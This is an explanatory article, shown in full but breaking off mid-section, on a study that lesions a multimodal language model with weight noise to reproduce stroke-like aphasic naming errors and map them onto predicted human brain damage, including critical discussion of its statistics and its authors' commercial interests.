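# Damaging Language Models to Mimic Stroke and Map How They Handle Language

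## The November 2026 report and the ideas behind it

The people who build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain only part of how they work. One way to learn more, borrowed from neurology, is to damage part of a model on purpose, record the errors it then makes, and compare them with the errors of people with brain damage. In November 2026 a team at the University of South Carolina led by Julius Fridriksson, who studies language loss after stroke, reported such an experiment in *Patterns*, a Cell Press journal. The team found that a damaged language model makes errors much like those of stroke patients. They used a statistical model to infer brain damage from the language model's errors. In roughly two thirds of the conditions tested, the inferred damage looked more like that of patients with similar errors than that of patients picked at random.

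*Replicating Aphasic Picture Naming in Large Language Models* (Desai, Yong and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster from a South Carolina group that partly overlapped with Fridriksson's team, examined in September 2025 whether damage to a language model can stand in for the effects of a stroke. Fridriksson's team posted its study as a preprint, a version released ahead of journal publication, in February 2026. The preprint's figures were still in use after the journal article came out in *Patterns*. *Нейросетям устроили искусственный инсульт. ИИ начал забывать, как говорить* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on that article, took its percentages from the preprint.

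### Aphasia and the argument from damage

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. Shown a picture of a sheep, one person with aphasia cannot say the word, another says "goat", and a third says "sheeb". Some people speak fluently but understand little of what others say to them. One proposed reason, described in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Why the brain misunderstands speech after stroke*, is that after a stroke the brain spends too little time on the individual sounds that make up words. *Enhancing Language Assessment and Rehabilitation* (2026) calls the differences among patients "contrastive yet graded", meaning that patients differ in kind but without sharp boundaries between the kinds. A count of how often a person makes each kind of error can therefore be more informative than a diagnostic label.

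Neurologists have used such patients to work out what parts of the brain do for more than 150 years. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who for years had been able to say little beyond the syllable "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Textbooks came to describe the damaged region, now called Broca's area, as the place where the brain produces speech. In the 1870s Carl Wernicke studied patients with damage further back, just above the left ear. National Geographic's *A New Clue to Where Speech Originates in the Brain* (2026) recounts that these patients could no longer understand speech, and their own words came out jumbled. Wernicke supposed that the brain matches sounds to meanings in this region. That explained why the patients could not understand speech, but not why they could not speak normally. Later researchers guessed that people who cannot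 follow their own speech cannot keep it in order.

Both discoveries rest on the inference that if damage to a region takes away an ability, the brain needed that region in some way for that ability. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), a Stanford group that has also damaged language models, write in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that aphasia is valuable because it provides causal links between brain regions and symptoms.

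Brain imaging alone cannot supply such a link. A scanner can show that a region becomes active while someone names a picture, but the region may be active because it does the naming, because it monitors the result, or because it receives signals from a neighbouring region and does nothing important with them. These cases look alike on the scan, but removing or disrupting the region distinguishes them.

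A study published in *Science* in the same month as the *Patterns* article combined the two kinds of evidence, recording brain activity and disrupting it. Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues worked with patients who were having surgery for tumours or epilepsy, some of them awake during the operation. According to National Geographic, the researchers saw neurons in one part of Wernicke's area become active about a quarter of a second before a patient said a word. The timing suggested that the neurons helped to prepare the word and did not only respond to its sound. When the researchers disrupted the signal with electrodes, the patients struggled to speak, which showed that speech depended on the area.

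Strokes are much less precise than electrodes for studying what each brain region does. Neighbouring regions that share a blood supply tend to be damaged together, so a single patient cannot show which of them caused the symptoms. The part of Wernicke's area that Chang's group studied also varies between people, from the size of a bean to the size of a nickel, which may explain why some people still speak normally after a stroke nearby. Leigh Hochberg, a neurologist who was not involved in the study, told National Geographic that assigning a single function to one part of the brain will probably turn out to be "a substantial oversimplification".

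Researchers therefore pool many patients. In lesion–symptom mapping, they trace the damaged tissue, or lesion, on each person's brain scan, measure how much of each region it has destroyed, and test whether people with more damage in a region do worse on a given task. If they do, the region probably contributes to the task. The evidence is stronger when damage to one region goes with one deficit and damage to another region goes with a different deficit. For example, large lesions at the front of the brain tend to go with agrammatism, in which people leave out grammatical words and endings, while lesions further back go with paragrammatism, in which people use them wrongly. A difference in task difficulty alone would not explain this pattern, because damage anywhere would impair the harder task first.

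Even so, a lesion's size does not alone determine its effect. In *Cortical hierarchy and aphasia severity*, Rangus, Busby and colleagues (2026), including Fridriksson, found that the effect of damage within the language networks varies with a region's place on a gradient. The gradient runs from cortex that deals with sensation and movement to association cortex, which combines information from many sources.

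Researchers can also infer lesions from symptoms. *Word-to-Lesion Mapping* (Ding and Mirman, 2026) aims to predict which of a person's brain regions are damaged from the words they produce. Fridriksson's team does something similar with errors, using what it calls a symptom-to-lesion model. This is harder than predicting symptoms from lesions, because it works only to the extent that damage in different places affects speech differently. When two lesions lead to the same errors, collecting more data on errors won't distinguish them.

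### Two pathways for language

Fridriksson's team relies on an account that divides language into two pathways, or streams, that serve both speaking and listening, rather than assigning speaking to Broca's area and listening to Wernicke's. The current form of this account comes from work by Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel in the 2000s, and Fridriksson's studies of stroke patients have contributed to it.

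The dorsal, or upper, stream links areas that process the sound of speech with areas in the parietal and frontal lobes that plan and carry out mouth movements. It mainly holds speech sounds, puts them in order and turns them into articulation. The ventral, or lower, stream runs through the temporal lobe, along the side and underside of the brain, and connects the sounds of words with their meanings. People rely on the dorsal stream to repeat a nonsense word, which has no meaning to help them, and more on the ventral stream to understand a sentence.

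This division suggests that damage to the ventral stream should produce mistakes of meaning, such as "goat" for "sheep", and damage to the dorsal stream should produce mistakes of sound, such as "sheeb". The prediction is rough because the division is a matter of degree, naming a picture takes both meaning and sound, and many strokes injure parts of both streams. The South Carolina team can still look for this pattern in a language model by checking whether its errors of meaning and errors of sound translate into damage in different parts of the brain.

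### What a language model is made of

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one. Given the words "The grass is", a working model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with a high probability for "green". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build sentences and whole conversations.

Vicuna-13B, the model that the South Carolina team damaged, processes text through 40 layers to produce a prediction. It represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, and each layer modifies the list, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens. How a layer modifies the list depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. Vicuna-13B has about 13 billion weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model's predictions improve on a large amount of text.

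Nobody assigns jobs to the layers. Training rewards good predictions regardless of where in the model the knowledge of grammar or of farm animals ends up, or whether it ends up in any one place. A trained network is therefore a similar puzzle to a brain, with the large advantage that a researcher can read every weight, change it and change it back. Tokens are pieces of written text and the model has no mouth to control, so unlike the brain, it has no obvious counterpart to the work of the dorsal stream.

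Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of such a network do, but they have not yet agreed on what the parts are. Many think an individual artificial neuron, a single unit inside a layer, is too hard to study by itself because it may respond to several unrelated things, so they look for patterns spread over many neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the field gave up on neurons too early. They report that neurons are mostly inactive, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will fire.

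### The missing outside standard

It is unclear how anyone could tell which side is right. Goodfire's researchers test a description of a neuron partly by using it to predict the neuron's activity. This is a sensible check, but it compares a claim about the model with a measurement taken inside the same model. Fridriksson and his co-authors think this is a general weakness of the field, because researchers judge their accounts of a model's parts by internal measures or by the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and have no independent standard to compare them with.

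They give two examples. The first is the probe, a small program used to read some piece of information, such as whether a noun is plural, from the numbers inside a layer. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a region can be active on a brain scan without the brain needing it. The second example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity down into a large set of features, many of which people can interpret. A different breakdown might make just as much sense, and nothing within the model shows which is correct.

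The complaint is fair, although interpretability researchers do often test for cause and effect by switching off a component and measuring how much worse the model gets. Stroke research adds a detailed vocabulary for the ways language fails, which a benchmark score doesn't provide. A clinician would see two different disorders in models that both get half the answers wrong if one confuses related words and the other gives no answer.

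It is harder to say whether the human brain is the right standard. Suppose an interpretability researcher claims that a certain layer stores word meanings, but damaging that layer produces errors unlike any patient's. The claim might be false, or the model might store meanings differently from a human brain. The authors accept part of this. They call it a strong assumption that error profiles, the shares of each kind of error, are comparable between brains and language models, and they treat mismatches as informative in their own right. A match is therefore stronger evidence for the researcher's claim than a mismatch is against it, and how strong depends on how easily a match could arise for other reasons.

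Fridriksson gives a simpler account of the original motive in Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA* (2026), a news agency's report on the publication. He reasons that language models learn from human language and that aphasia is a breakdown of human language, so it was natural to ask whether a model with altered layers would show something like aphasia on the tests given to patients. He also points out that these models are used where failures have consequences, and that people can rarely explain why a given system fails the way it does. One further hope for the project is that engineers could remove parts of a model that can be damaged without harm, leaving a smaller model that uses less energy. Another is that a model damaged to make the same kinds of errors as a particular patient could serve as that patient's "digital twin", on which doctors could try out treatments.

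### The method in outline

The team calls its method the Brain-LLM Unified Model, or BLUM (LLM is the usual abbreviation for large language model). It has three steps.

1. Using records of people with chronic aphasia after a stroke, 410 in all, the researchers fit a symptom-to-lesion model, which takes a person's error profile and estimates how much damage each of 24 language-related brain regions has suffered.
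2. They disturb the weights in one layer of the language model at a time, more or less severely, and give the damaged model items from the same clinical tests that the patients took: naming pictures, completing sentences and answering short questions. They sort its answers into the same types of error.
3. They feed the damaged model's error profile into the symptom-to-lesion model, as if it came from a patient. The output is a map of the brain damage that a person with those errors would be likely to have. The researchers compare this map with the real lesions of the patients whose errors were most similar.

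The map in the third step describes the language model's errors in terms of human brain regions. It does not locate anything inside the model, which has no such regions.

Fridriksson told Europa Press that comparisons between human language and AI have so far been almost entirely correlational, and that the new approach establishes cause and effect for the first time. A recent example of a correlational study is a brain-imaging study in *eLife*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Human brains track who did what to whom*. It examined how brains and language models represent sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which have the same words but opposite meanings, and suggests that brains and models organise such meanings quite differently. Studies like this look for similar activity in the two systems without damaging either.

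In BLUM, strokes cause the patients' errors, and altered weights cause the model's. BLUM connects the two sets of errors by comparison, which shows that they are alike but does not directly show whether they arise in the same way. Fridriksson makes this distinction in the Europa Press account, where he says that the correspondence is between patterns of failure and not between actual structures.

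### Patents and companies

Some of the authors stand to gain if the method is widely adopted, as they disclose in the preprint. Fridriksson and Jeff Charney have ownership interests in two companies, ALLT.AI and NXTLLM, which hold patents related to BLUM. On 3 February 2026, Fridriksson and a co-author, Roger Newman-Norlund, filed a provisional US patent application as inventors of methods used in the study. The other authors declare no competing interests. A university endowment funded the research, and the authors state that the endowment's funder had no role in the design or analysis.

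ALLT.AI announced the preprint on 17 February in a press release, *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026). The release lists the company's co-founders, Fridriksson as chief executive and chief scientific officer, and Charney, a former marketing executive known for insurance advertisements, as president. It also invites "strategic partners" to join them. Its statement that "the AI failed like a human brain" is bolder than Fridriksson's remarks in November. The release calls BLUM a patented framework, although the granted patent it lists covers the symptom-to-lesion step, and the application for the whole BLUM procedure was still pending.

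None of this makes the findings wrong, but it affects who can check them, because the outside standard the team offers the field is its own collection of patient records. ALLT.AI advertises that a competitor would need more than a decade to replicate its datasets. The team offers behavioural data on reasonable request but, to protect patients' privacy, shares lesion data only with qualified researchers who sign a data use agreement. A laboratory that wants to rerun the comparison on the same patients will need the cooperation of a group with a commercial interest in the result.

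## How patients' speech errors are used to predict brain damage

### The patients and the two tests

The patient records come from an archive of 410 people at the University of South Carolina's Aphasia Lab. In their February preprint, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used only about half of these people, 214 for the picture-naming test and 184 for the sentence test. The rest lacked either adequate lesion data or a transcript of their individual wrong answers. The method needs the transcripts because it depends on what a person said instead of "sheep", which a total score doesn't record. The preprint's overlap map of the lesions covers 301 people, so missing lesion data probably ruled out about a hundred patients and missing transcripts most of the others.

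All the patients had strokes in the left hemisphere only, had a clinical diagnosis of aphasia, and spoke English well before the stroke. An earlier study from the same laboratory, *The Wernicke conundrum revisited* (Matchin, den Ouden and colleagues, 2021), suggests what such patients are like. Its 218 stroke survivors were 60 years old on average and had had their first stroke an average of three and a half years earlier. Their lesions averaged about 121 cubic centimetres, or half a cup, with a standard deviation of 97, so the damage ranged from slight to very extensive. They had 15 years of education on average. The researchers recruited them through local advertisements, so the group probably included few people who were too ill or too isolated to volunteer.

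The first of the two tests is the Philadelphia Naming Test (PNT), in which a person names 175 drawings of common objects. The team chose it because people with every type and severity of aphasia have trouble finding words. The second test uses only ten items from the Western Aphasia Battery–Revised (WAB-R), a general examination of speaking and understanding. Some of these items are sentences to complete, and the others are questions with short answers. Completing a sentence resembles what a language model does when it predicts the next word.

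Ten items give a coarse picture of a person's errors. Each answer counts for a tenth of the total, and an error type that makes up 5% of someone's answers in the long run has a 60% chance of not appearing. The PNT allows much finer distinctions.

### Sorting the answers

The team sorts every answer with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions adapted from earlier aphasia research, including work by Gary Dell, a psychologist known for a computer model of how people retrieve words. An answer counts as no response if the person stays silent until time runs out or says "I don't know". Otherwise, the next question is whether the person said a real English word. A real word is correct if it matches the target or an accepted synonym. An incorrect real word is classified by whether it resembles the target in meaning, sound, both or neither, while an invented word is classified only by whether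 it sounds like the target.

| Answer | Real word? | Related in meaning? | At least half the sounds shared? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goat" for sheep | Yes | Yes | No | Semantic |
| "rat" for cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| "sheep" for sheet | Yes | No | Yes | Formal |
| "chair" for sheep | Yes | No | No | Unrelated |
| "sheeb" for sheep | No | – | Yes | Nonword |
| "dovan" for sheep | No | – | No | Neologism |
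| silence, "I don't know" | – | – | – | No response |

The researchers then merge formal and nonword errors into a single phonemic type, which leaves six types of error.

A computer program applies the tree to large sets of answers. It checks whether two words are related in meaning by looking them up in two databases. One records which words people think of when given another word, and the other records which things belong to similar categories. To compare sounds, the program takes pronunciations from a dictionary and counts the fewest sounds it would have to add, drop or swap to turn one word into the other. Turning "sheep" into "sheeb" takes one swap and leaves two of the three sounds in place, which is above the 50% threshold. A pronouncing dictionary doesn't list invented words, which is presumably why the rule for nonwords also accepts an overlap of half the letters.

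Saying "ship" for "sheep" is a formal error under the tree, because the words share two of three sounds and are unrelated in meaning. The preprint's overview figure labels it a mixed error, which looks like a mistake.

To check the program, a speech-language pathologist and a linguist independently classified every response and settled their differences by discussion. Fridriksson and colleagues report that the program agreed with the final labels more than 97% of the time, with 27 discrepancies in 908 wrong answers. Disagreements were most common near the boundaries between types, particularly between semantic and unrelated errors. The program uses two databases to draw that boundary, so it labels an answer unrelated if neither lists the connection, even when a human listener would see it at once.

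This is good agreement, but it shows only that the program follows the tree as trained people do. The tree sorts answers by their form, and answers of the same form can have different causes. Someone who says "rat" for "cat" may have confused two animals whose names happen to sound alike, or may have had trouble with both meaning and sound. The 50% threshold also divides a continuum, so if two patients have the same underlying problem but one distorts words slightly more, that patient's errors may be classed as neologisms and the other's as phonemic errors.

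Giving no response was the most common error on both tests. Phonemic errors and neologisms were more frequent on the PNT, and unrelated words were more frequent on the WAB-R.

### Turning a scan into 24 numbers

Each patient also had an MRI scan, and a trained neurologist traced the lesion by hand on the T2-weighted images, which show old stroke damage clearly. Because brains differ in size and shape, software stretched each scan to fit a standard template. A large lesion can distort this step, so the software first filled the damaged area with a mirror image of the same area in the right hemisphere, which these patients' strokes had spared.

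The researchers then laid a Johns Hopkins University atlas, which divides the brain into 189 regions, over each standardised lesion. For each region, they calculated the lesion load, the proportion of its voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) inside the lesion. If a region has 2,000 voxels and the lesion covers 500 of them, its lesion load is 0.25.

The language analyses used 24 regions in the left hemisphere, chosen in advance because earlier studies, including the laboratory's own, had linked them to language. The dorsal group, tied mainly to speech sounds, includes parts of Broca's area, the neighbouring strips of cortex for movement and touch, and the superior temporal gyrus, the ridge along the top of the temporal lobe. The ventral group, tied mainly to meaning, includes the middle and inferior temporal gyri lower down and the angular gyrus behind them. Three of the 24 regions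 are white-matter tracts, bundles of fibres that connect distant areas. The most prominent region in the results is one of these tracts, the superior longitudinal fasciculus, which runs between the back of the brain and the frontal lobe.

Lesion load weights all the tissue in a region equally, which is a rough approximation, especially for a tract. Two lesions that each destroy a quarter of a tract both give a lesion load of 0.25, but one that cuts straight through the tract may disconnect the areas at its two ends, while one that runs along an edge may leave most of the connection working.

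### A regression for each region

The symptom-to-lesion model is a set of 24 linear regressions, one for each region. Each predicts the region's lesion load from the person's error profile:

predicted lesion load = baseline + (weight 1 × share of semantic errors) + (weight 2 × share of phonemic errors) + …

and so on through the six types. These weights are coefficients of the regression and have nothing to do with the weights inside a language model. A fitting procedure chooses the baseline and the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and actual lesion loads, added up over all the patients, as small as possible.

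In this example, which uses invented numbers, a patient names 40% of the pictures correctly, and the regression for one region has a baseline of 0.05.

| Error type | Share of answers | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Phonemic | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.180 |
| Mixed | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.000 |
| Neologism | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.035 |
| No response | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.080 |
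| Unrelated | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to 0.33. Adding the baseline gives a prediction of 0.38, so the stroke has probably destroyed about 38% of the region. If a second patient made the same number of errors but with the first two shares swapped, to 20% semantic and 10% phonemic, the prediction for this region would fall to 0.31. It would rise in a region where semantic errors have a larger weight than phonemic ones. Repeating the calculation with each region's weights gives 24 numbers, which together form the predicted lesion. The equations work for any error profile, from a patient or a language model.

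The researchers also tried support vector regression, which can capture nonlinear relationships. It did about as well, though slightly worse in most regions. They conclude that the link between errors and damage is mostly linear. They may be right, but around 200 patients might also be too few for a more flexible method to find a more complicated pattern.

### How accurate the predictions are

A regression fits the patients used to build it better than it fits anyone else, so the team tested the regressions with leave-one-out cross-validation. They set one patient aside, fitted the regressions to all the others, predicted the excluded patient's lesion, and repeated this for every patient. They then calculated R² for each region. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the regression does no better than guessing the average lesion load for everyone.

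Of 24 brain regions, the team best predicted damage to the superior longitudinal fasciculus, with an R² of 0.26 using the PNT and 0.21 using the WAB-R items. The next best results with the PNT were 0.22 for both the posterior middle temporal gyrus and the superior temporal gyrus, and 0.21 for the posterior superior temporal gyrus. With the WAB-R items, they were 0.15 for the posterior middle temporal gyrus and 0.14 for the posterior superior temporal gyrus.

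Fridriksson and colleagues call this "moderate-to-high accuracy", but that overstates how well the method works for a single patient. Suppose that lesion loads in the tract have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (another invented figure). Guessing the average for every patient would typically be wrong by about 30 points. With an R² of 0.26, knowing the patient's speech errors cuts that to about 26 points. If the regression predicts that a stroke has destroyed 40% of the tract, the true figure could easily be 15% or 65%, which is too wide a range for a surgeon to rely on.

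Speech errors do carry information about where the damage is, though not much per person. With more than 200 people, an R² of 0.26 is very unlikely to be due to chance, and averaging over a group reduces the uncertainty that makes a single prediction unreliable.

A low R² also means that the regression's predictions stay close to the average. At an R² of 0.26, they vary about half as much from patient to patient as the real lesion loads do, and in a region with an R² of 0.04, about a fifth as much. Every predicted lesion map therefore looks partly like the average lesion of the whole group, whatever speech errors the patient made.

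The usual approach, predicting language problems from brain damage, works better. The preprint cites studies in which lesion location accounts for more than 60% of the variation in the severity of people's aphasia. Overall severity is easier to predict than the extent of damage in one region. People also recover to different degrees in the years after a stroke, which weakens the connection between errors and damage.

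### Blood vessels and neighbouring regions

The team also ran ordinary lesion–symptom mapping on the same patients to see which errors were associated with damage to which regions. The results broadly fit the two-stream account. Formal errors and neologisms were associated with dorsal damage, semantic and mixed errors with ventral damage, and unrelated words with both.

To check how consistent this map was across the two tests, the researchers ranked the 24 regions by how strongly damage in each was associated with a given type of error, once for the PNT and once for the WAB-R, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order in both. It was 0.72 for formal errors, 0.65 for semantic errors, 0.46 for no response, 0.36 for mixed errors, 0.21 for neologisms and 0.11 for unrelated words. The last three are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The map is therefore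 fairly consistent for formal and semantic errors, which matter most to the two-stream account, but inconsistent for neologisms and unrelated words. Even the higher correlations may partly reflect overlap between the two samples. If 301 people had lesion data, at least 97 of them were in both samples, with the same lesions each time.

Strokes follow blood vessels, so they often damage the same regions together, which makes it harder to tell which regions matter. When the researchers tested regions one at a time, many appeared to matter. They then used stepwise regression, which keeps a region only if it improves the prediction made from the regions already included. Far fewer regions remained, most often the posterior superior temporal gyrus, the precentral gyrus (the movement strip) and the posterior insula (a patch of cortex folded inside the brain). Many of the others had probably looked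 important because strokes damaged them along with regions that were.

Some researchers build this overlap into their analysis. Kropp, Varkanitsa and colleagues (2025), in *Using unsupervised dimensionality reduction to identify lesion patterns predictive of post-stroke aphasia*, used a statistical method to find representative patterns of damage in 107 people with left-hemisphere strokes, then related these patterns to the severity of the aphasia. The South Carolina regressions, by contrast, treat each region separately.

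Shared blood supply is less of a problem for predicting lesions than for working out what a region does. If two regions are nearly always damaged together, errors caused by damage to one also help predict damage to the other, so a region with no role in language could have a fairly good R². The middle occipital gyrus, which mainly serves vision, was among the moderately well predicted regions on the PNT. Naming a picture may depend on this region because the person has to see the picture, or the strokes that reach it may tend to damage language areas too. Accuracy was also generally higher for large regions that many strokes had damaged, so the ranking of regions by accuracy partly reflects where strokes occur. A predicted lesion is therefore best read as showing which strokes tend to accompany these errors, and some regions in it may not have contributed to them.

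### Patients from a single centre

Leave-one-out testing cannot show whether the regressions would work on patients from another hospital, because each patient set aside came from the same archive as the others, with the same tests and the same procedure for tracing lesions. Fridriksson and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with having only English-speaking patients. An error that is rare in English may be common in a language with many word endings, and a regression fitted to English speakers cannot reliably weight it.

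Studies that predict language impairment from brain lesions often lack external validation and compare only a few methods, according to *Establishing Empirical Benchmarks for Lesion-Based Prediction of Language Impairment After Stroke*, a conference poster by Algieri, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2026).

An outside group might be able to do part of the checking without the laboratory's help, because Matchin and colleagues posted their subjects' lesion maps and behavioural data online in 2021 for anyone to download. The BLUM preprint offers only restricted access. However, refitting the regressions would require every wrong answer sorted by type, not just test scores.

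### The dispute over Wernicke's area

Neurologists also disagree about what some of the regions do, most sharply about Wernicke's area, which overlaps with some of the regions where the team predicted damage best. The chapter *cognitive neuroscience of language*, on the laboratory website of preprint co-author Rutvik Desai, calls the old division of labour between Broca's and Wernicke's areas "largely obsolete".

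One challenge came from a study of 72 people with primary progressive aphasia, in which a degenerative disease gradually damages the brain's language areas. Unlike stroke damage, this damage does not follow the arteries. Marsel Mesulam and his colleagues found that trouble understanding words was associated with shrinkage at the front tip of the temporal lobe, far from Wernicke's area, while trouble understanding sentences was associated mainly with shrinkage in the frontal and parietal lobes. To explain why strokes in Wernicke's area nevertheless impair both, Mesulam proposed a "double disconnection", in which the stroke cuts fibres passing through the area and so isolates the regions that support word and sentence understanding.

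Matchin, Fridriksson and colleagues tested Mesulam's account in stroke patients. They used sentences such as passives, in which word order alone is a poor guide to who did what, and controlled statistically for trouble recognising objects or knowing which things go together. Damage to the same middle and posterior parts of the temporal lobe was associated with poor understanding of both words (in 180 people) and sentences (in about 130). If Mesulam were right, the people who struggled with sentences should have had broken connections to the frontal lobe, but the researchers found no significant evidence of this. Their results favour the classical view of Wernicke's area, at least for strokes.

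Evidence from surgery points the other way. Levy, Leonard and colleagues report in *Resection of putative "Wernicke's area" is neither necessary nor sufficient* that surgeons can remove the area without causing Wernicke's aphasia, and that patients can develop the condition after surgery that spares it. Surgical cuts do not follow the blood supply as stroke damage does, so these cases are a useful check on stroke data. The check is imperfect because, unlike a stroke, a slow-growing tumour may give the brain time to move language elsewhere before the operation.

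Some of the disagreement may be about where the borders of Wernicke's area lie. Levy's group says the term usually refers to the rear third of the superior temporal gyrus. The journal version of the stroke study, *The Wernicke Conundrum Revisited* (Matchin, den Ouden and colleagues, 2022), defines the area as the middle of that gyrus plus the middle and rear of the groove below. Brain damage could therefore destroy much of one region and spare much of the other.

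*A neural code for generative speech production in human Wernicke's area* (Silva, Leonard and colleagues, November 2026) places the zone that speech depends on in the rear part of the left superior temporal gyrus. In the study, Edward Chang's group disrupted speech with electrodes and also analysed lesions. The zone's activity differed from that of nearby cortex, which responds to the sound of one's own voice, and it reflected features of the whole upcoming word rather than individual sounds or mouth movements. The signal was stronger before a long word such as "caterpillar" than before "cat", according to National Geographic, and the zone passes a kind of blueprint for the word to areas that plan the movements. The classical view that Wernicke's area supports comprehension could also be right, since comprehension could depend on tissue slightly further forward or lower down.

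None of this changes the results of the South Carolina regressions, which don't depend on any theory of what a region does. If anything, the new study makes one of them easier to understand. Damage to the posterior superior temporal gyrus was among the best predicted on both tests, and the region was one of the few that remained after the stepwise analysis. Both tests require people to speak, and damage to a region that prepares words is a simpler explanation for the errors than the older guess that these patients cannot follow their own speech.

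The preprint counts the superior temporal gyrus as a dorsal region, which ties it to speech sounds. The study's zone that represents whole words does not fit this label neatly, although it could represent the sound of the whole word and not its meaning. The team also applies the same atlas regions to everyone, although the zone's size varies, so two patients with the same lesion load in the posterior superior temporal gyrus may have lost very different amounts of the tissue that prepares words.

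## How the language model was damaged and what errors followed

The regressions can turn any error profile into a predicted lesion, so the next step is to get error profiles from a language model. The model has to take the same tests as the patients, and the longer of the two tests consists of drawings, which ruled out models that accept only text. Fridriksson and colleagues could have connected a text-only model to a separate image-recognition program, but then a wrong answer might have come from that program instead of the damage.

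### A model that can name pictures

The team used LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, an open model that handles pictures and text together. Its image encoder, CLIP, turns a drawing into lists of numbers. A connecting module converts these into the form in which Vicuna represents words, and Vicuna then processes the drawing and the question together and produces an answer. The researchers damaged only Vicuna's 40 layers. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, July 2026), a study by many of the same researchers, compares this to a stroke that spares object recognition, after which a person can see that a picture shows a sheep but cannot find the word.

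The team also needed a model with public weights, because an outside laboratory cannot damage commercial models such as ChatGPT, whose developers keep the weights private. LLaVA's weights are public, and the team judged that 13 billion were enough for the model to fail gradually, as patients do. Fridriksson and colleagues call the model "state-of-the-art", but that description was out of date by 2026, since Vicuna appeared in March 2023. A newer model might fail differently.

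Even undamaged, the model gets some pictures wrong. When Yang and colleagues asked it in July for a one-word answer to each drawing, it named 158 of the 175 correctly. They dropped the other 17 and scaled the results back up to 175. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the same group, kept all 175 pictures. It found that the model misidentifies drawings of some objects that patients name easily, such as a ball, an iron and a rake, and damage to Vicuna's layers doesn't explain those errors.

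For the sentence test, the researchers gave the model the clinical instructions with a few additions, such as a request to use no more than one word. They recorded the first word of the reply after removing artefacts such as a repeated question. The model always produced its most probable token, so the same damaged model gives the same answers every time. The answers were then sorted in the same way as the patients' answers. One weakness is that damage may affect the model's ability to follow instructions as well as its ability to find words. If a damaged model begins a correct answer with a stray word, the scoring could count it as wrong.

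### Noise in the weights

The team damages a weight by multiplying it by a random factor:

w′ = w(1 + ε)

Here w is the original weight, w′ is the damaged one, and ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each weight gets its own ε, and the researchers set σ, the noise level. If a weight is 0.5 and ε is 0.3, the weight becomes 0.65. If ε is −1.4, the weight becomes −0.2.

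The second case is more serious because the weight has changed sign. A layer multiplies incoming numbers by weights and adds up the products. A smaller weight contributes less to the total, but a weight with the opposite sign pushes the total in the wrong direction. This happens whenever ε falls below −1, and how often it does depends on the normal distribution from which ε is drawn.

| Noise level (σ) | Weights that change sign | Weights that more than double in size |
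|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.9 | 30% | 36% |

At σ = 0.1, a sign change requires a value at least ten standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of less than one in a sextillion. At σ = 1.9, a value about half a standard deviation below the mean is enough. Raising σ can therefore turn slight blurring into wholesale scrambling.

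A layer can absorb a good deal of noise because it adds up many products, and the random changes to them partly cancel out. If a total has 5,120 terms of equal size and the same sign, the noise at σ = 1.9 is typically only about 3% of the total, because it grows with the square root of the number of terms. But if the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the total is small, and the same noise can be larger than the total. Real layers contain both kinds of total. This may be one reason why moderately damaged models often give a related word. Many terms could support the broad category, while the choice between a sheep and a goat depends on a finer balance between opposing terms.

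In November, Yang and colleagues gave three reasons for using this kind of noise. They can increase it gradually, they can apply it to one layer at a time, and it preserves much of the statistical structure of the weights, since large weights tend to stay large and weights near zero stay near zero. They also liken it to Gary Dell's account of aphasia, in which damage weakens the connections between words, meanings and sounds. The comparison works best at low noise levels. The average of ε is zero, so the noise doesn't weaken connections overall, and at σ = 1.9 the typical size of an affected weight roughly doubles. Unlike dead brain tissue, which sends no signals, heavy noise adds strong wrong signals to the model.

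Setting weights to zero seems closer to a stroke, and other groups damage models that way. In July, Yang and colleagues reported that they had tried zeroing weights, using data from 81 patients, but preferred noise partly because it matched more of the patients' error profiles. Since the team chose noise partly for this resemblance, a later finding that the damaged model resembles patients is somewhat less surprising.

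### From 7,200 damaged models to about 2,000

Three settings define each artificial lesion: which layer it hits, how much of the layer it affects, and how strong the noise is (σ). To set the extent, the researchers pick some of the layer's 5,120 units at random, so an extent of 10% means 512 units. A unit is one position in the list of numbers that represents a token. In July, Yang and colleagues described damaging a unit as disturbing all the weights in the layer tied to that position, both those that draw in information from earlier tokens and those that process it afterwards. At σ = 1.9, about 3% of the layer's weights change sign when the extent is 10%, and about 27% do when it is 90%.

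For the February preprint, the team combined all 40 layers, nine extents from 10% to 90%, and 20 noise levels from 0 to 1.9. This gave 7,200 conditions, each with its own version of the model. In 360 of them, the noise level was zero, so the model was unchanged.

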